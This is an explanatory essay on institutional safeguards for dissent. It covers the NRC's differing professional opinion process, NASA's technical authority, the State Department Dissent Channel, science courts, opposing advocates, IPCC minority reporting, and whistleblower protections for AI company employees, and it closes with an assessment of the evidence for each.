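The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its staff challenge the agency's settled positions by filing a *differing professional opinion*. It created the process around 1976, apparently because some of its staff had been taking technical concerns to the public. The procedure works like this, according to the NRC (2023):

1. An employee or contractor who can't settle a disagreement informally submits a form that identifies the agency's position and explains what is wrong with it.
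2. A programme manager screens the submission and may spend about 10 business days looking for a quick resolution.
3. A panel of NRC experts who had no part in the original decision reviews the issue and writes a report.
4. A senior manager reads the report, decides, and gives the dissenter reasons.
5. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

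A separate "non-concurrence" process handles objections to documents that are still in draft.

Few people use either procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in a decade, which had led to 24 decisions. There were about 23 more opinions and 67 non-concurrences between 2014 and 2018, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

The agency surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there in 2014, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight thought the panel was independent and knowledgeable, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received awards. The results are good, but the survey left out everyone who had quit, and people who felt mistreated were probably more likely to quit.

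Other surveys were less favorable. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of participants in an internal survey about non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. The agency's inspector general had looked into such complaints in 2010 and found that several people had received lower ratings right after filing objections, but he could not establish that the objections were the reason.

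The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a redacted internal study that collected two decades of survey results. In 1994 some employees called filing a dissent "suicidal to your career". The share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. But in 2015 about a third of staff still believed that using the formal processes harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know. The study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but suggested that people who suffer reprisal may be afraid to report that too.

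The NRC redacted the dissenters' answers to the 2016 survey, saying so few had responded that readers might identify them. According to Utility Dive, an unredacted copy showed that every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The replies are too few to show how common retaliation is, but they are unlikely to reassure an engineer deciding whether to file.

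The process has also been slow. An inspector general's audit in 2000, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some cases had gone on for years. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not be used to test the others.

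A dissent can be pointless if its review takes too long. When a backup diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the licence allowed the reactor to run for only 10 days without it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to as long as 62 days, and some of its staff formally objected. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a Union of Concerned Scientists account, reports that the review panel agreed with several of their points. But resolving such a dissent took months even when the agency kept to its schedule, so the 62 days could easily run out before the dissenters got an answer.

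In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), reviewers will now set aside their other work, and a screening tool will rank each dissent by its importance for safety. In two trials on draft documents, the new process took an average of 7.5 days. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended faster decisions and more ways to settle disputes without escalating them. Mike King, who heads the agency's staff, said that many of the disputes are "not all that safety significant" and that reviews will be just as thorough.

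A faster process would have suited the Palo Verde dissenters. But the agency being challenged also decides how much the challenge matters, and two trials on drafts are little evidence of how well a review of about four weeks would work in a hard dispute over a reactor. The change comes while the NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook, with 27 rulemakings under way. In September two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the agency for every formal dissent its staff had filed about the overhaul (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

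It is unclear how often the process changes a decision for the better. Harrison's interviewees widely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent reason to have them, but it means their survival isn't evidence that they make reactors safer.

### Giving dissenters a signature

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan, a manager with a schedule to meet could no longer waive a launch constraint alone, as the manager of the booster project had done six times in a row before the Challenger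 accident.

NASA now puts programme managers in charge of budgets and schedules, and puts engineering, safety and medical officials, who report separately, in charge of technical requirements. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for a flight of Discovery, because foam might break off the fuel tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, but he knew their objections when he decided, and so did the press. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight was safe.

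In 2024, NASA sided with some engineers who worried about the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule and brought it back from the space station empty. The capsule landed safely, but this caution left its two astronauts in orbit until the following March. A safe landing doesn't prove who was right, since a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster usually ends well. NASA also had little data on how well its dissent process worked. Harrison's comparison of agencies, which drew on a 2013 study, found that NASA measured the process only through questions in staff surveys.

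The State Department's Dissent Channel gives objectors much less power, because officials can proceed without the dissenter's signature. The department created it in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can send a dissenting message to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who are supposed to reply, and the rules forbid reprisals.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The warning quickly reached the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, who read it and replied. But Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, so there was little time to act on it.

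Dissents sent through the channel also leak. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and the press had a draft before they submitted it. The White House press secretary said the diplomats "should either get with the program or they can go". A leak can give a dissent more force, but it also gives managers a reason to exclude potential dissenters from discussions. The historian Hannah Gurman has argued that the channel served largely to contain dissent within the department. Any internal channel carries this risk, because people who receive a polite reply may feel they have done their duty.

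### Advocates for each side

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed settling scientific disputes in what people later called a *science court*. Advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other in front of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would publish a judgement on the facts. Elected officials would then decide what to do.

In 1976 a presidential task force recommended trying a science court, but the government never ran a full test of one. The governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Besides the line's effects on health, the farmers cared about whether it was needed and why it should cross their land, and a court confined to scientific facts could not have ruled on those two questions.

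The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea of a science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), with a change that meets this objection. Scientists would still argue the case, but a jury of ordinary citizens would judge it, considering the policy as well as the facts. The residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge did something similar. Nobody has compared such a court with an ordinary expert committee on the same question, so the argument for it is mostly theoretical.

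The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans can uncover more information than one neutral investigator can.

A regulator can tighten a rule, relax it or leave it alone. Searching for evidence that the rule is too weak costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time, as does a separate search for evidence that it is too strict. If both searches succeed or both fail, the regulator leaves the rule alone. The regulator can't see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the final decision.

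Suppose the regulator hires one neutral investigator, who earns *T* if the rule is tightened, *R* if it is relaxed and *N* if it stays the same. The investigator's expected pay depends on which searches they make:

- Both searches: ¼*T* + ¼*R* + ½*N*
- Only the search for weakness: ½*T* + ½*N*
- Only the search for excessive strictness: ½*R* + ½*N*

The pay for making both searches is the average of the pay for making each one alone, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. Since the second search costs another $1,000, no choice of *T*, *R* and *N* will make the investigator look at both sides.

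Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates. One earns $5,000 if the rule is tightened, and the other earns $5,000 if it is relaxed. When both search, each wins a quarter of the time and earns $1,250 on average, which more than covers the $1,000 cost of searching. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. So both search, and the regulator hears the evidence for each side.

The argument depends on paying investigators by result. If the regulator can check the investigator's work, as in the Gujarat audits, a neutral investigator may do just as well. Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, which is why courts make litigants disclose documents. The two sides also need similar resources. If the advocate for a reactor's neighbours can't afford an engineer, the operator will win whether or not the reactor is safe.

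Most American states fund an advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed companies lower returns in states with an advocate. These states may also differ in other ways, and a lower return isn't necessarily a better decision. Still, the finding suggests that paying somebody to argue for a scattered public can counter the advantage that Stigler and Olson attributed to concentrated industries. In nuclear safety, by contrast, Congress has barred the NRC since the early 1980s from paying the expenses of outside groups that intervene in its hearings.

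### Publishing the disagreement

In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisory committee wrote that it did not have enough information to be sure that a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld the letter and approved construction. Congress found out, and in 1957 it made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor licences. The commission could still overrule the committee, but no longer in secret. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was hurt.

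An expert body can also hide disagreement by reporting only what all its members accept. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not agree on how to model it. The IPCC disclosed the omission and added that larger rises were possible, but many readers probably remembered only the range.

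Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this the same year in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the panel, by stressing agreement, had played down the possibility of rapid ice loss. If nine experts expect half a metre of sea-level rise and one expects two metres, a consensus report would give half a metre, but city planners deciding how high to build a sea wall would also want to know about the higher estimate. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the panel to report minority interpretations and explain why experts disagreed.

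The IPCC later moved in that direction. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 with very high emissions, and separately noted that it could not rule out almost two metres because of uncertainty about the ice sheets. Readers get both the mainstream estimate and a possibility that most experts consider unlikely.

Publishing minority views can also mislead people about how many experts hold them. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that 53% of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although most climate scientists already emphasised human ones. Stating the numbers on each side helps, but perhaps not enough. In experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler, people who saw how many experts took each side thought the experts were more divided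 if they also read one comment from each side. A minority report therefore needs to make its case without giving the impression that experts are evenly split.

### Leaving and speaking out

When internal channels fail, a dissenter can go to the authorities or the press. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

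The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- let employees criticise the company publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
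- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. These laws may not protect a researcher who warns that her company is about to train an uncontrollable model, because training it may not break any law.

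California's SB 53 was the first US state law to fill part of this gap for advanced AI. The table compares it with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress, and with the European Union's rules.

| | California's SB 53 | Grassley's bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 | Expressly covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
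| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the AI Act |
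| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people in the company | Federal officials, Congress, and certain people in the company | The company, the authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report concerns, and to update them monthly on what the company is doing about those concerns. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

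SB 53 would probably not have protected Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, if he had stayed and the company had punished him. He built AI systems rather than checking them, and he told the public instead of the attorney general. Either fact alone would probably have left him uncovered. An older California law protects nearly all employees, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law.

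Grassley's bill would cover many more people and would stop companies from using contracts to remove the protection. Existing federal law already bars companies that sell shares to the public from retaliating against employees who report that the company is deceiving its investors. Anthropic's staff therefore gained some protection when the company went public in November, but only for reporting dangers that the company has misrepresented to shareholders.

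European law protects a wide range of people who report dangers, but only if the danger involves a breach of the law. A person who goes to the press is generally protected only if the authorities failed to act in time, if going to them would have been risky or useless, or if the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. These rules may not help much if an engineer is employed in San Francisco, where many of the relevant people work.

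No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions, and the European protections for AI whistleblowers are only four months old. A judge may have to decide, for instance, whether a worrying laboratory test result gives an employee reasonable cause to believe that a model poses a "specific and substantial" danger.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that legal protection alone may not be enough. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities significantly altered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is often a victim and whistleblowers can claim a share of the money it recovers. In other industries they exposed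 14%. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. A reward might be risky here, because it would also encourage false alarms, and a regulator can check an invoice much more easily than a prediction about an AI system.

Speaking out can harm the public too. An employee who publishes evidence that a model can help make a weapon may also reveal how to make it. Companies that fear leaks tend to share less internally, so fewer people can notice a problem. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of these harms if the regulator has staff who can understand them.

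### How strong the evidence is

| Safeguard | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocates | Controlled experiments on individuals and small groups | Good evidence that they beat having no dissent, and some that sincere dissenters do better. Israel's experience is a warning that officials can ignore both. |
| The NRC's dissent process | Five decades of use and many staff surveys | Fair evidence that some dissenters get a proper hearing, and that many staff fear using it. Little evidence on whether decisions improve. |
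| NASA's technical authority | A few well-documented decisions | Fair evidence that objections now reach the top. |
| The Dissent Channel | Individual cables, often known through leaks | Weak evidence of any effect on policy. |
| Opposing advocates | A formal model and comparisons of electricity regulation | Fair evidence that they influence prices. None on catastrophic risks. |
| Published minority views | Changes at the IPCC and in reactor licensing | Good evidence that disagreement becomes visible. Weak evidence that people then act on it. |
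| Whistleblower protection | Studies of corporate fraud | Fair evidence that employees expose wrongdoing, often at a high price. None yet for the AI laws. |

The best experiments are about devil's advocates, who are probably among the least useful of these safeguards once senior officials have made up their minds. NASA's approach looks more promising for catastrophic risks, though the evidence for it is thinner. It relies on people who sincerely hold the objection, and the person in charge must either accept the objection or overrule it on the record. A company could copy this by requiring its head of safety to sign off on each new model and publishing any decision to go ahead without the signature.

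Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect, because the NRC has published summaries of its decisions on differing professional opinions for years. Engineers with no connection to the agency could review the old cases, judge which dissenters later proved right, and check whether managers were more likely to accept those dissenters' objections than mistaken ones.
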